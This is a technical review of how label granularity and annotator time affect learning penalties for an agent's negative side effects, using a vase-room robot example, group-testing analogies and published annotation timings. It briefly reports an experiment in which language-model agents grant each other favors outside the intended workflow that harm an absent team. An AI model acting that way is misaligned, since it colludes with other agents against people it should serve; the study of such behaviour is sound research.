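# Label granularity and annotator effort in learning penalties for side effects

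## Side-effect penalties and the human labels that teach them

A robot or software agent can do its task well and still cause damage, because its instructions describe the task and omit most of what people want left unchanged. A *negative side effect* is an unwanted change to the environment that the agent's task reward does not cover. One remedy is to ask people which of the agent's actions they accept and use their answers, or labels, to learn a *penalty function*, which penalizes the agent for harmful actions in given states. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error under safety limits, usually call it a cost function. A label may cover one action or an entire run, and this *granularity* affects both how much human effort it takes to learn the penalty and how precisely the penalty targets the harmful step.

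According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), reinforcement learning researchers have also used alternatives to human labels, penalizing agents for putting states out of reach and training agents to recognize actions they cannot undo. Neither signal fully matches what people mind. Cracking an egg is irreversible but usually welcome, and a muddy footprint on a carpet annoys the owner even though it washes out. For language-model agents that operate software tools, researchers have mostly looked for side effects during evaluation.

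### A robot in a room of vases

In *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that must cross a room quickly and may break vases on the way. They describe the room as a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. A *state* $s$ is what the model records at one moment, which here is the robot's coordinates, whether a vase is present, and whether the floor has carpet. An *action* $a$ is a move in one of four directions, which succeeds with probability 0.8. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that one run produces. The *task reward* $R_T(s,a)$ is −1 for each move, so the best policy for the task takes the quickest route to the goal.

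If a vase stands on that route, the robot breaks it. The planner is working correctly, since the reward has no term for vases. Breaking a vase on carpet counts as a mild side effect, and on hard floor as a severe one. Anand and colleagues restrict "side effect" to the immediate effects of an action, which lets a penalty attach to a single state and action. If the robot nudges a vase toward the edge of a shelf and it falls an hour later, the fall is outside their definition.

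The vase room is the running example from here on. In it, a run lasts 70 steps and about 1 step in 100 is harmful. Both numbers are illustrative, not measured on a robot. If harmful steps occurred independently, a run would be free of harm with probability $0.99^{70}$, or about 0.49, so roughly half of all runs would include at least one broken vase. Real harm is more clustered, because a robot that repeats its route encounters the same vase every time.

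### A price on harm or a ceiling on it

Anand and colleagues add the learned penalty for each state and action to the task reward, with fixed weights:

$$R = \theta_1 R_T + \theta_2 \hat{R}_N$$

Their penalty $\hat{R}_N$ is 0 for an acceptable action, −5 for a mild side effect and −10 for a severe one, and both weights equal 1 in their experiments. Suppose a detour around a vase takes six extra moves and every move succeeds. The robot goes around the vase on hard floor, where the detour loses less reward than the penalty of 10, but drives through it on carpet, where the detour loses more than the penalty of 5. Doubling $\theta_2$ would make the robot go around on carpet too, so the outcome there depends on a weight that the annotators did not supply.

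Avoiding side effects also takes time. In the simulated vase room, a robot that ignored side effects reached the goal at an average cost of 36.0, while one that knew the true penalty did so at 54.5. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a similar tension in an experiment on language-model agents that grant each other favors outside the intended workflow. When the experimenters penalized favors that harmed an absent team, cooperation became safer, partly because the agents cooperated less.

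The alternative keeps harm out of the reward and puts a ceiling on it. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, write the standard problem as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b$$

where $R$ is the task reward, $C$ is the cost of an action, $b$ is the threshold, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can make later steps count for less. With a cost of 1 per broken vase, no discounting and $b = 0.1$, the robot may break one vase in ten runs on average. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, assume that the designer knows the threshold and that only the cost function has to come from feedback. They allow costs of 0 or 1 and nothing between, because people find a plain safe-or-unsafe verdict simpler to give. A weighted penalty asks more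 of the annotator, or of whoever sets the scale, since the size of each penalty decides which detours are worth making.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty weight is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. The weight sets how much harm counts against the main objective, but the designer only learns the resulting level of harm afterwards. In one of their examples, it took seven full training runs to find a weight that left a neural network with about half of its parameters, while a constrained method can require only one.

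Some levels of side effects also cannot be produced by any penalty weight. Suppose three routes cross the vase room: one takes 20 moves and breaks two vases, one takes 27 moves and breaks one, and one takes 32 moves and breaks none. With a penalty of $w$ per vase, the one-vase route beats the shortest route only if $w$ exceeds 7, and beats the harmless route only if $w$ is below 5. The robot therefore never takes the one-vase route, even though it is the best route for an owner who will accept at most one broken vase per run. Limiting the expected number of broken vases to one does not quite meet this owner's needs either, because a robot that chose between the 20-move and 32-move routes by coin toss would average one broken vase and only 26 moves per run, but would break two vases in half its runs. Low and colleagues instead constrain the share of acceptable runs, which they set at 90% in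 their main experiments.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that fixed weights may suit soft preferences, and avoiding a scuffed carpet is perhaps one of these. The Lagrangian method, a common way to solve the constrained problem, also uses a weighted penalty, but it raises the weight while the policy exceeds the threshold and lowers it when the policy is below the threshold. Chirra and colleagues train their policies this way.

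### Labels from fine to coarse

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, treat granularity in time as a spectrum that runs from a single state, through segments and episodes, to the agent's behavior as a whole. Take one 70-step run in which the robot breaks a single vase, on hard floor, at step 33. An annotator could face any of these questions about it:

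| Label | Sample question | Answer | Where the harm may lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | May the robot change whether a vase is intact? | No | Any step that breaks a vase |
| State | The robot is about to drive into a vase on hard floor. Is that acceptable? | No | Step 33 |
| Segment | Did anything unacceptable happen in steps 31 to 40? | Yes | 10 steps |
| Checkpoint | Had the run gone wrong by step 20? By step 40? | No; yes | 20 steps |
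| Trajectory | Was the whole run acceptable? | No | 70 steps |

Feature labels are hard to place on this scale. Metz and colleagues give them a dimension of their own, since a remark about vases applies wherever there is a vase, not just at one moment. Feature labels are fine-grained in that they name the property that matters. State labels can also vary in detail. Anand and colleagues ask for approval or disapproval of an action, sometimes with its severity. When they don't ask for severity, they record every disapproved action as severe, so breaking a vase on carpet gets a penalty of −10 instead of the correct −5.

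Annotators who label segments need a rule for segments that contain both safe and unsafe states. Chirra and colleagues show the evaluator the whole trajectory, divide it into contiguous segments, and have the evaluator label a segment unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. They expect less consistent answers if the label depends on the number of unsafe states or on the evaluator's own judgment. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, also consider a numerical label, the total reward over the segment, which for the vase room could be the number of breakages.

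A checkpoint label covers everything from the start of the run to a given step. Low and colleagues assume that a violation is permanent, so a run that has gone wrong by step 20 has also gone wrong by step 40. Under this assumption, if a run is labeled clean at step 20 and in violation at step 40, the harm happened between steps 21 and 40. The assumption holds for a broken vase, but not for a puddle that the robot spills and then mops up, if the owner is content with the result.

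### What a verdict on a whole run leaves open

Labeling a whole run takes 70 state labels, 7 labels on ten-step segments, or one trajectory label. An annotator who judges randomly chosen steps will approve about 99 for every harmful one.

Accepting a whole run rules out harm in all 70 steps at once, but rejecting it shows only that at least one step was harmful. With the illustrative numbers, a rejected run contains about 1.4 harmful steps on average, so copying the verdict onto every step would mislabel nearly 69 harmless ones. Working out which steps caused the verdict is the problem of *credit assignment*. Chirra and colleagues do copy verdicts in this way, and rely on harmless steps also appearing in accepted segments. They show that the error is guaranteed to disappear only when a segment is one step long. Coarse verdicts can also become uninformative. In their driving simulations, the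 untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have failed, so they used single-step feedback from a script.

A learner that can generalize needs fewer fine labels than the number of steps suggests. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a preliminary version of the vase-room work, lists only three combinations of vase and carpet that occur: neither, a vase on hard floor, and a vase on carpet. A few well-chosen labels could in principle teach the whole penalty if the learner already knew that position was irrelevant, but a robot in a real house isn't given such a short list of combinations.

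*The Helpful Agent Problem* gives a rough indication of how much it helps to locate the harm, using automatic software checks in place of people. The rate of harmful favors was 43.9% without feedback, 25.5% when a failed check came with a list of all the files edited in the last round, and 20.7% when the feedback identified the exact code at fault. Most of the improvement thus came with the less specific feedback. The negative examples used to train language-model agents have also been mostly coarse, consisting of whole trajectories, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do*.

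### Minutes, labels or trajectories

A *feedback budget* is the total human effort available, and how much more of it fine labels use depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose, with invented timings, that an annotator watches a run at one step per second and then needs five seconds for each answer. The annotator gives one verdict per run on ten 70-step runs, and a verdict on every step of another ten runs of the same length. Both plans use ten trajectories, but the fine plan uses 700 labels instead of 10, which is 70 times as many. It takes 70 minutes instead of 12.5, which is only 5.6 times as long because the annotator has to watch the runs under either plan.

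CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) found something similar with real annotators, who judged pairs of long answers from a language model, in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Picking the better answer took 419 seconds. Picking it and also marking good and bad passages, with reasons, took 455 seconds, or 9% longer. The simple choice yields one training pair, while the longer protocol can yield 10.4 on average, one from the choice and 9.4 from the passages marked as bad. The longer protocol is therefore more than nine times as fast per pair. CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs, since some kinds may be less useful for training.

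Annotation time includes the time to understand what is on the screen, so asking a smaller question may not save time. In *Cost-Sensitive Active Learning for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2018), the researchers labeled complete brain scans because radiologists would have had to retrieve and examine the whole scan even to label a single frame. Labeling times per scan spanned three orders of magnitude, so the number of labels would have been a poor measure of effort. A question about a feature can save time when it doesn't require such context. In a case study by Raghavan and Jones, described in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021), judging a feature's importance for classifying documents took about one-fifth as long as labeling a document.

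*A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) says that actual annotation time is probably the best measure of annotator effort, and cautions that comparisons between query strategies may come out differently under another measure. Simulated annotators have no annotation time to measure, so Chirra and colleagues count queries, using about 1,950 for their own sampling method and 2,000 for its rivals. Anand and colleagues assign each form of question a number of units that stands for time or mental effort. Their adaptive feedback selection, which chooses both the state and the form of the question, uses up to 400 units in the main simulations. These units can't be converted into Chirra and colleagues' query counts. In *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?*, Xu, Jha and colleagues (2026) track both the number of completed queries and the total effort they take. A coarse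 label that takes little effort can still be a poor choice if it reveals too little for that effort, so later comparisons use bits per minute.

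## How much a label tells per minute of human time

A learner gains little from an answer that it could have predicted. Information theory measures how unpredictable an answer is by its *entropy*. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes with probability $q$, its entropy in bits is

$$h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

The entropy of a yes-or-no answer is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely, and it falls toward 0 as one of them becomes certain. If annotators make no mistakes, this entropy equals the answer's *information gain*, the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty. Dividing the gain by the annotation time gives bits per minute, which can be used to compare quick questions with predictable answers to slow questions with unpredictable ones.

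### State labels against trajectory labels

In the vase room, 1 step in 100 is harmful, so a verdict on a randomly chosen step gives $h(0.01)$, or about 0.08 bits, of information on average. A rejection gives 6.6 bits, but 99 verdicts in 100 are approvals, which give less than 0.02 bits each.

If harmful steps are independent, about half of all 70-step trajectories are clean, so a label for a whole trajectory carries almost exactly 1 bit, about 12 times as much information as a state label. The trajectory label therefore gives more information per minute if it takes less than about 12 times as long to produce.

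Suppose a state label takes 5 seconds and a trajectory label takes 35, with 30 seconds to watch the run at a little over two steps per second and 5 to answer. The state label then gives about 1.0 bits per minute and the trajectory label about 1.7. This result is sensitive to the assumed times. If the run plays at one step per second instead, the trajectory label takes 75 seconds and gives only 0.8 bits per minute, less than the state label.

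Bits per minute is a sensible measure when the feedback budget is a fixed number of minutes and there are plenty of questions to fill them. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) accounts for human effort differently. Its robot chooses among four kinds of question, and the algorithm divides the information gain of each by the logarithm of the effort it is assumed to take. The assumed effort is 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a choice between two trajectories, and 5 for a yes-or-no verdict on one trajectory. A demonstration therefore needs only about 1.9 times as many bits as a verdict to be the better choice, although it takes four times the effort. In simulations with a scripted teacher, the robot still asked for verdicts more often when the algorithm accounted for effort than when it did not.

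Dividing the gain by the logarithm of the labeling time penalizes slow questions only lightly. With times in seconds, the 75-second trajectory label would score more than four times as high as the random state label, even though it gives fewer bits per minute. The ranking can also change with the unit of time, which doesn't happen when the gain is divided by the time itself.

### When harm is common, or the learner picks the states

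Raising the rate of harm $p$ from 1% to 10% reverses the result. The chance of a clean run, $(1-p)^{70}$, falls to about 1 in 1,600, so the annotator rejects nearly every run and a trajectory label carries less than 0.01 bits. A label on a random state then carries more, 0.47 bits.

| Label | Assumed time | Bits per minute if 1% of steps are harmful | Bits per minute if 10% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
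| State | 5 seconds | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| Ten-step segment | 9 seconds | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 70-step trajectory | 35 seconds | 1.7 | 0.01 |

An untrained robot that breaks things all the time is in the right-hand column, and it may move to the left-hand one as it learns. Starting with trajectory labels would therefore use the first minutes of annotation on answers anyone could have guessed. The ten-step segment does best in both columns because it avoids most of a full run's viewing time and, at the lower rate of harm, its label is much less predictable than a state label.

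The state label also gives more information per minute if the learner can choose which states to show. If it shows a state to which it assigns a 50% probability of harm, the verdict carries 1 bit in 5 seconds, or 12 bits per minute, seven times the rate of the trajectory label. Choosing trajectories more carefully would not close this gap, because a yes-or-no answer can carry at most 1 bit and the label on a random trajectory already does.

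Even crude selection of states makes state labels more informative. A state label matches the trajectory label's 1.7 bits per minute once the selected states have about a 2% chance of being harmful, which is only twice the average, and it gives 8.7 bits per minute at 20%. Showing the annotator only moments when the robot is close to an object might be enough to raise the chance above 2%. Finding states with nearly even odds of being harmful is harder, because it requires a fair estimate of where the learner's predictions are uncertain, which may not be available at the start of training.

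### Pooled blood tests

Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, addressed a version of this problem that arose when the United States was screening army recruits for syphilis. He proposed mixing blood from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears the whole group. After a positive result, the laboratory tests each man separately. A trajectory label is like a pooled test, with steps in place of men and harm in place of infection.

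For groups of $n$ men and an infection rate of $p$, the expected number of tests per man is

$$\frac{1}{n} + 1 - (1-p)^n$$

The first term is each man's share of the pooled test, and the rest is the chance that his group tests positive and he needs a test of his own. Dorfman calculated that at a 1% infection rate the best group size is 11, which requires 20% as many tests as individual screening. At 10% the best size is 4, which requires 59% as many. At 30% even the best size requires 99% as many.

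According to Dorfman, pooling is worthwhile only if infection is rare enough and a group is easier to test than its members are one by one. Blood easily meets the second condition, because a mixture takes one laboratory test however many men contributed to it. Robot runs meet it only in part, because the annotator gives one answer per run but needs time to watch every added step.

Later work on group testing expresses these savings in bits. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett explain in *Group Testing* (2019) that each test has a yes-or-no result and so reveals at most 1 bit. When defects are rare and pools are fixed in advance, about half the tests in the best designs come back positive. If each step independently causes harm with probability $p$, a pool has even odds of testing positive when it contains $\ln 2 / (-\ln(1-p))$ steps. That is about 69 steps when $p$ is 1%, so the 70-step run is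 almost ideal as a pool at that rate. When $p$ is 10%, it is between 6 and 7 steps.

Dorfman's groups of 11 are much smaller than 69, and only about 10% of them test positive. Each positive group requires 11 more tests, so the scheme works best when positive groups are fairly uncommon. A better follow-up method allows larger groups. At 1% prevalence, the method in *A strategy for finding people infected with SARS-CoV-2* (2020) uses groups of 35 and 0.12 tests per person, compared with about 0.20 for Dorfman's. Any method that must identify nearly everyone correctly needs at least $h(0.01)$, or about 0.08, tests per person, where $h$ is the entropy.

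After rejecting a run, the annotator can find a harmful step by repeatedly halving the run, a procedure Aldridge and colleagues call binary splitting. In a 70-step run, the annotator starts by judging the first 35 steps. If they are acceptable, the harm must be in the other 35, and the search continues there. Otherwise, it continues in the first 35. Finding one harmful step takes at most seven such verdicts. At the assumed viewing speed and 5 seconds per answer, they take a little over a minute, while 70 separate state labels take nearly six. Binary splitting needs only continuous clips, whereas many other group-testing designs mix items from across the population, which works for blood but would give an annotator an incoherent video.

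Aldridge and colleagues report that if defects are independent and more than about 38% of items are defective, no pooling scheme needs fewer tests on average than testing items one by one, even though a pooled test takes no more effort than a single one. States that the learner has selected because either label is equally likely are above this threshold, at 50%. Pooling and selection both make an answer less predictable, so a learner that is very good at selecting states has little use for pooling them.

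### Mistaken labels

So far the annotator has always been right. Suppose instead that each verdict flips at random with probability $\rho$. An answer that would have been yes with probability $q$ is now yes with probability $q' = q(1-\rho) + (1-q)\rho$, and its information gain falls to

$$h(q') - h(\rho)$$

The subtracted term is the part of the answer's unpredictability that comes from the annotator's mistakes. If mistakes randomly flip 10% of answers, an answer with even odds carries about 0.53 bits instead of 1. Aldridge and colleagues give the same quantity, $1-h(\rho)$, as an upper limit on the information per test under this kind of noise, however the tester designs the pools.

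Annotator mistakes remove a larger share of the information from labels on rare events. In 1,000 random steps from the vase room, the annotator would reject 9 of the 10 harmful steps and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Most rejections are therefore mistakes, and the information in a state label drops from 0.08 bits to 0.025. At the assumed times, the state label now gives 0.3 bits per minute and the trajectory label 0.9, so the trajectory label's advantage grows from less than twofold to threefold.

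Assuming equal error rates probably overstates how informative labels on long runs are, though, because a brief breakage is easier to miss in a 70-step video than in a single frame. Group testing also has a model for this, based on infected blood that becomes too dilute to detect. In this *dilution* model, each defective item independently fails to register with some probability, so a pool with several defects is more likely to test positive than a pool with one.

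If an annotator watching a run misses each harmful step with probability 0.3 and never raises a false alarm, the trajectory label carries about 0.60 bits, or 1.0 bits per minute, roughly the same rate as error-free state labels. About 19% of accepted runs then contain harm, so a learner that treats each acceptance as clearing all 70 steps would mark some broken vases as harmless.

### Harm that repeats

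The calculations also assume that steps are independent, which a robot's steps are not. Suppose the average is still 1 harmful step in 100, but all the harm occurs in one run in ten, and those runs average seven harmful steps each. A random state label still carries 0.08 bits. The trajectory label now has a 10% chance of being a rejection, so it carries 0.47 bits instead of 1, and its rate drops to 0.8 bits per minute. The state label then gives more bits per minute, even though the average rate of harm and the annotation times are unchanged.

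Similar states also share answers. Anand and Saisubramanian list three combinations of vase and carpet, so a learner needs at most 3 bits to know which are acceptable. A single run of 70 steps has 5.7 bits of uncertainty when the steps are treated as independent. That figure is higher because it measures uncertainty about which steps in the run were harmful, while the penalty function needs to record only what makes a step harmful. Once the annotator has rejected one breakage on hard floor, a learner that recognizes the combination gains nothing from a second such rejection. The rates in the table are for a learner that treats every step as unrelated to the others, so they overstate how long new labels remain informative for a learner that generalizes.

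Aldridge and colleagues discuss a related case in which infections cluster in families or other communities. If whole communities always become infected together, the tester only has to find which communities are affected, which takes far fewer tests. A robot's learner could reduce the number of labels in the same way if it knew which states belong together. In a real house, it would have to discover that grouping while it learns the penalty.

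Shared features can make a coarse label useless for a particular question. Suppose the learner knows that breaking a vase on hard floor is unacceptable, but thinks breaking one on carpet is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable. A run in which the robot breaks a vase on each surface is certain to fail, so its label gives no information about carpet. Group testing theorists call the carpet vase *masked*, because the known harm alone would have produced the same result. A state label on the carpet vase alone gives one full bit of information.

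### Bits that change the robot's route

A bit can also be accurate and new but useless to the robot. The *value of information* measures how much the robot's expected performance improves if it gets the annotator's answer before choosing a policy. If the robot would choose the same policy whatever the annotator said, the answer has no value by this measure.

Suppose the robot can ask about one of two objects in its path, and each question takes 5 seconds. The robot loses 10 points for breaking an object if the owner minds, none if the owner doesn't, and 1 point for each extra move.

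- A vase on carpet: the robot gives even odds that the owner minds, and the detour takes one extra move.
- A stack of newspapers: the robot gives a 10% chance that the owner minds, and the detour takes two extra moves.

The question about the vase yields 1 bit of information and the question about the newspapers 0.47 bits, so a robot that maximizes information gain asks about the vase. But it would go around the vase even without an answer, because driving through has an expected penalty of 5 points and the detour loses only 1. The answer helps only if the owner doesn't mind, in which case it saves one move, so its expected value is 0.5 points per run.

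The robot would drive through the newspapers without asking, since the expected penalty is 1 point and a detour would lose it 2 points. If it asks and learns that the owner minds, it takes the detour and loses 2 points instead of 10. This saves 8 points with probability 0.1, so asking is worth 0.8 points per run. Asking about the newspapers therefore has the higher value of information, even though the robot is fairly sure of the answer.

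The same distinction affects the choice between coarse and fine labels. Suppose that each of the 70 steps is independently harmful with probability 0.01, that a harmful step costs 10 points, and that the robot can avoid any single step by a safe detour of six moves. The expected penalty for a step is 0.1 points, so the robot makes no detours. If the annotator rejects the run, the chance that any given step was harmful rises to about 2% and the expected penalty to 0.2 points, which still doesn't justify a detour. If the annotator accepts the run, the robot has even less reason to make one. The trajectory label therefore carries a full bit but doesn't change what the robot does. A label on one random step carries only 0.08 bits, but it has a 1% chance of revealing a harmful step, which the robot can then avoid, saving 4 points per run. The step label is therefore worth 0.04 points per run.

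The trajectory label has two advantages. After a rejection, a robot might switch to an entirely different route if one is available. A rejection can also start a useful series of questions, since at most seven more answers would find a harmful step. A learner that judges each question only by its immediate value may never begin that search.

In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) object to information gain on similar grounds. Many settings of a reward function's parameters produce the same reward, and many rewards produce the same behavior, so it wastes questions to learn every parameter precisely. In one of their examples, a parameter matters for only a few trajectories, yet information gain gives it no less weight than one that affects nearly all of them.

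Calculating the value of information exactly can take a lot of computation, since the robot must work out its best policy for each possible answer to each possible question. Ellis and colleagues raise this problem with an earlier method based on *regret*, the reward lost by acting on the wrong reward function, because that method has to find the best trajectory for any reward function it considers. As a compromise, they have the designer choose a measure of agreement between reward functions, such as whether they rank trajectories in the same way. The learner then asks the question that should bring its remaining candidates closest to agreement. Information gain is a special case of this criterion.

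The criterion was tested on a synthetic task, a simulated assistive robot and a language task, with simulated people comparing pairs of trajectories. It outperformed information gain by up to 85% at learning rewards that carried over to new settings. The simulated people answered in line with their true preferences about 95% of the time. The two methods were compared per question, without accounting for how long a person would take to answer.

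## Measured time and error for fine and coarse judgments

The rates in bits per minute so far are based on invented timings of 5 seconds for a state label and 35 for a trajectory label. Researchers have timed people on similar tasks, including comparing clips of simulated robots, correcting video captions and tracing failures in the logs of software agents. No study appears to have timed people labeling the same side effects both step by step and run by run.

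### Understanding, watching and deciding

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between pairs of video clips. Each clip lasted 1 to 2 seconds, and contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer the average query. With short clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation. With longer clips, rating time grew roughly linearly with clip length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips within this linear range. The learner got more information from each longer clip, but less per frame.

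On the simulated robots, the learner got much less information from comparing single frames than from comparing clips, and would have needed significantly more frame comparisons to do as well. A script answered the queries in that test, so the result doesn't show how long a person would take to answer them. The human raters were judging skill, and a breakage may be easier to recognize than a good hop, but an annotator still has to make sense of the scene.

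The time to give $k$ answers about one scene therefore has three parts:

$$T = F + vL + kD$$

Here $F$ is the fixed time to understand the scene, $v$ is the viewing time per step, $L$ is the number of steps, and $D$ is the time to decide on each answer. For a single state, the viewing term is close to zero. Suppose the 5-second state label consists of 4 seconds of understanding and 1 second of deciding. Judging all four of the robot's possible moves from one position then takes 8 seconds, while judging one move in each of four unrelated positions takes 20. If understanding takes 1 second and deciding takes 4, the times are 17 and 20 seconds, so judging the moves from one position saves only 3 seconds.

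With the high fixed time per scene, four labels on one scene give more bits per minute than four labels on separate scenes if they carry more than 40% as much information. They may carry less than that when no vase is nearby, because all four moves are then harmless and the first approval makes the other three easy to predict.

Annotators can also give several labels after a single viewing. *Much Ado About Time* (2016) points out that rewatching an L-second video takes a worker another L seconds. Its annotators had 157 possible labels to consider, too many to keep in mind during one viewing, but a short list of household side effects would be manageable. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects two kinds of label from one viewing by having people choose the better of two clips and record their reasons.

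*Action-Agnostic Point-Level Supervision for Temporal Action Detection* (2024) reports that people who named the action in single video frames spent most of their time choosing the category. Annotators who judge only whether something is harmful have fewer options to choose from, so $D$ is probably smaller.

*A Generalized & Robust Framework For Timestamp Supervision in Temporal Action Segmentation* (2022) reports a user study in which people took 54 seconds per minute of video to mark the start of every action, 40 seconds to label one frame in each action, and 21 seconds to label a few random frames. An earlier study had measured 300 seconds for complete labels, so the design of the labeling software may matter as much as the granularity. Annotators' marks for the same starting point had a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. At the playback speed assumed for the vase room, that would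 be an error of three or four steps.

*SF-Net* (2020) describes a quick way to get fine labels from a full viewing. Its annotators paused the video when they recognized an action and picked the category, and the software recorded the time. This took almost no longer than labeling the video as a whole, whereas annotators who mark where each action begins and ends often watch a video many times. An owner watching the robot could similarly press a key when a vase breaks, which would locate the harm in little more time than it takes to label the whole trajectory. This works only for harm that is visible when it happens, and someone watching a software agent may not notice a deleted file until it is needed.

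### Words and passages

*Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006) reports how long six graduate students and two technology workers took to judge whether single words would help to sort documents by topic, and then to sort whole documents. A word took 2.82 seconds on average and a document 14.31. Time correlated only weakly with document length (0.29), perhaps because people stopped reading closely once they had recognized the topic. An annotator looking for side effects can't stop reading closely partway through, because the harm may come in the last few steps.

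The participants nevertheless rated documents slightly easier to label than words (4.2 versus 3.8, where 5 meant very easy). One participant had dismissed "ct" as irrelevant and only learned from the documents that it stood for cents. Questions about a robot's surroundings could similarly confuse an annotator who sees a feature's name without an example.

Raghavan and colleagues used the recorded answers to simulate a learner that asks about one document and up to ten words per round. On news about Hurricane Mitch, seven documents with word labels gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.60, compared with 0.04 for the documents alone. At the measured speeds, labeling seven documents and the accompanying 50 words takes about 4 minutes, and labeling 22 documents without words takes a little over 5. Compared with the seven documents and their words, the 22 documents scored 0.03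 to 0.11 higher on the four other problems with recorded human answers, but they scored only 0.08 on the hurricane topic. For the time spent, word labels therefore worked far better on one topic and roughly as well on the rest. Topic labels also differ from judgments about side effects, because most readers would agree on which words identify a topic, but only the owner of a vase can say whether a robot may move it.

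In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to mark irrelevant passages and factual errors in a language model's answer, note missing information and write a corrected version. In a separate task, the same workers compared four answers in pairs. Each task took about 6 minutes per question, although the fine-grained task covered only one answer. Reading probably took much of that time in both tasks, as it seems to have done in the timings by CH-Wang and colleagues.

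Models trained on the fine-grained feedback did better on all three kinds of error than models trained on preferences. Finding a false sentence in an answer resembles finding a harmful step in a run, but is easier in one respect, because the workers had source passages to check the sentence against.

### Yes-or-no answers and corrections

In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) measured how the form of feedback affected human effort and the trained models. The 136 participants, with a median age of 20, watched short clips and checked written descriptions of them, half of which contained errors. One group answered yes or no, another marked the wrong words, a third replaced them, and a fourth could rewrite the description freely.

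Yes-or-no answers were significantly faster than the other three kinds, and marking words was faster than replacing them or rewriting in free text. Participants handled each part of a description significantly more accurately with free text than with the other kinds, which did not differ significantly from one another.

Shahriari and colleagues then used the feedback to train two vision-language models, which take video and text as input, to judge whether descriptions were accurate:

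| Feedback | Accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy of Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words marked | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Yes-or-no answers brought most of the improvement for both models, and marking which words were wrong brought no more, even though it located the error. These scores are uncertain because the test set had only 10 clips. The prompts also included the human feedback, so the scores may partly reflect how well a model reads an answer already in its prompt.

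Coarse answers were hard to refine afterwards. When a language model expanded yes-or-no answers into full sentences, it often had to generate a correction that the answers didn't contain, and Video-LLaVA's accuracy fell from 65% to 26%. Expanding word replacements the same way raised accuracy from 68% to 82%.

Sessions lasted at most 30 minutes, but quality still fell significantly in the last quarter. The quality of free-text answers fell the most and ended below that of both marking and replacing words. Participants also sped up, which could reflect practice, boredom or both. If side-effect labeling is similar, an annotator's labels will be worse in the tenth hour than in the first, particularly when the questions are demanding. Checking captions differs from judging side effects in that the answers are factual and errors are common. An annotator who approves 99 steps in 100 may lose concentration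 sooner.

### When finer questions don't help

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024), Collins, Kim and colleagues trained reward models to predict how much people would like a computer-generated image. One model learned from people's overall ratings of about 5,000 images. The others also used AI-generated scores for up to twelve attributes, such as whether an image was distorted or showed the actions named in the prompt. The model trained on overall ratings alone made the best predictions for new images.

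Collins and colleagues suggest several explanations. The overall ratings averaged judgments that people made with different uses in mind, from phone backgrounds to presentation slides. The AI-generated scores may not have matched human opinion, the reward model may have been too simple to combine them, or the attributes may have added no useful information.

In their second experiment, they replaced the human ratings with a rule based on three known attributes. Labels on those three attributes produced a better reward model than the coarse labels, and adding further attributes helped little. Labels on only the wrong attributes did much worse. A designer who asks which objects a robot may touch would be collecting labels on the wrong attribute if the owner mainly minded noise.

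The experiments assumed that every label takes the same effort, but Collins and colleagues also timed people comparing pairs of images. Giving an overall preference took 52.7 seconds, and answering a question about a single attribute took between 12.8 and 56.1 seconds. Answering all eight attribute questions would take 186 seconds, which is about 3.5 times as long as giving an overall preference. It would be eight times as long if every label took the same time.

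Annotators were quickest when asked which image was funnier, but they were unsure 98.6% of the time. They were slowest on the question about distortion, which had the lowest share of unsure answers, at 31.3%. Speed alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a fine question. These were questions of taste about images, and people may be much surer whether a side effect such as a broken vase is acceptable.

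### Reading the logs of software agents

Judging a software agent is closer to side-effect labeling because the annotator has to follow the agent's actions over many steps. Even a single verdict can take a lot of work. In *OSReward* (2026), three annotators independently judged each run of a computer-using agent, and each had to read every screenshot, thought and action first.

*SearchAuditor* (2026) reports that failed runs of search agents averaged 73.1 messages, about as many as the steps in a vase-room run, but contained 65,100 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At an assumed 0.75 words per token and 240 words per minute, reading one run would take almost three and a half hours. Even if both verdicts were equally likely, a judgment would then give only about 0.005 bits per minute, compared with the 1.7 assumed for the vase room. In the study, a language model proposed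 likely error locations, and annotators then checked them.

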